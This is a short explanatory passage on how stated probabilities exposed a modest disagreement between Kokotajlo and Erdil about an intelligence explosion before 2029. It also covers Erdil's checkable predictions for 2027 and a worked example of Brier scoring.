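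Giving probabilities can also show that a disagreement is smaller than expected. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo talks to Ege Erdil, who had helped write the essay that called Yudkowsky's arguments unfalsifiable. Patel expected a debate. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Erdil gave it about 20%. They agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that either probability was high enough to need a serious plan. If they had only said that it "might" happen or "probably won't", they could have kept arguing without noticing how close their views were.

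Erdil also made predictions for the end of 2027, including some that ordinary people will be able to check. He expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

The larger question, whether the explosion happens, will take until the start of 2029 to settle. A forecast of 50% will score 0.25 either way. Erdil's 20% will score 0.64 if the explosion has happened by then and 0.04 if it hasn't.
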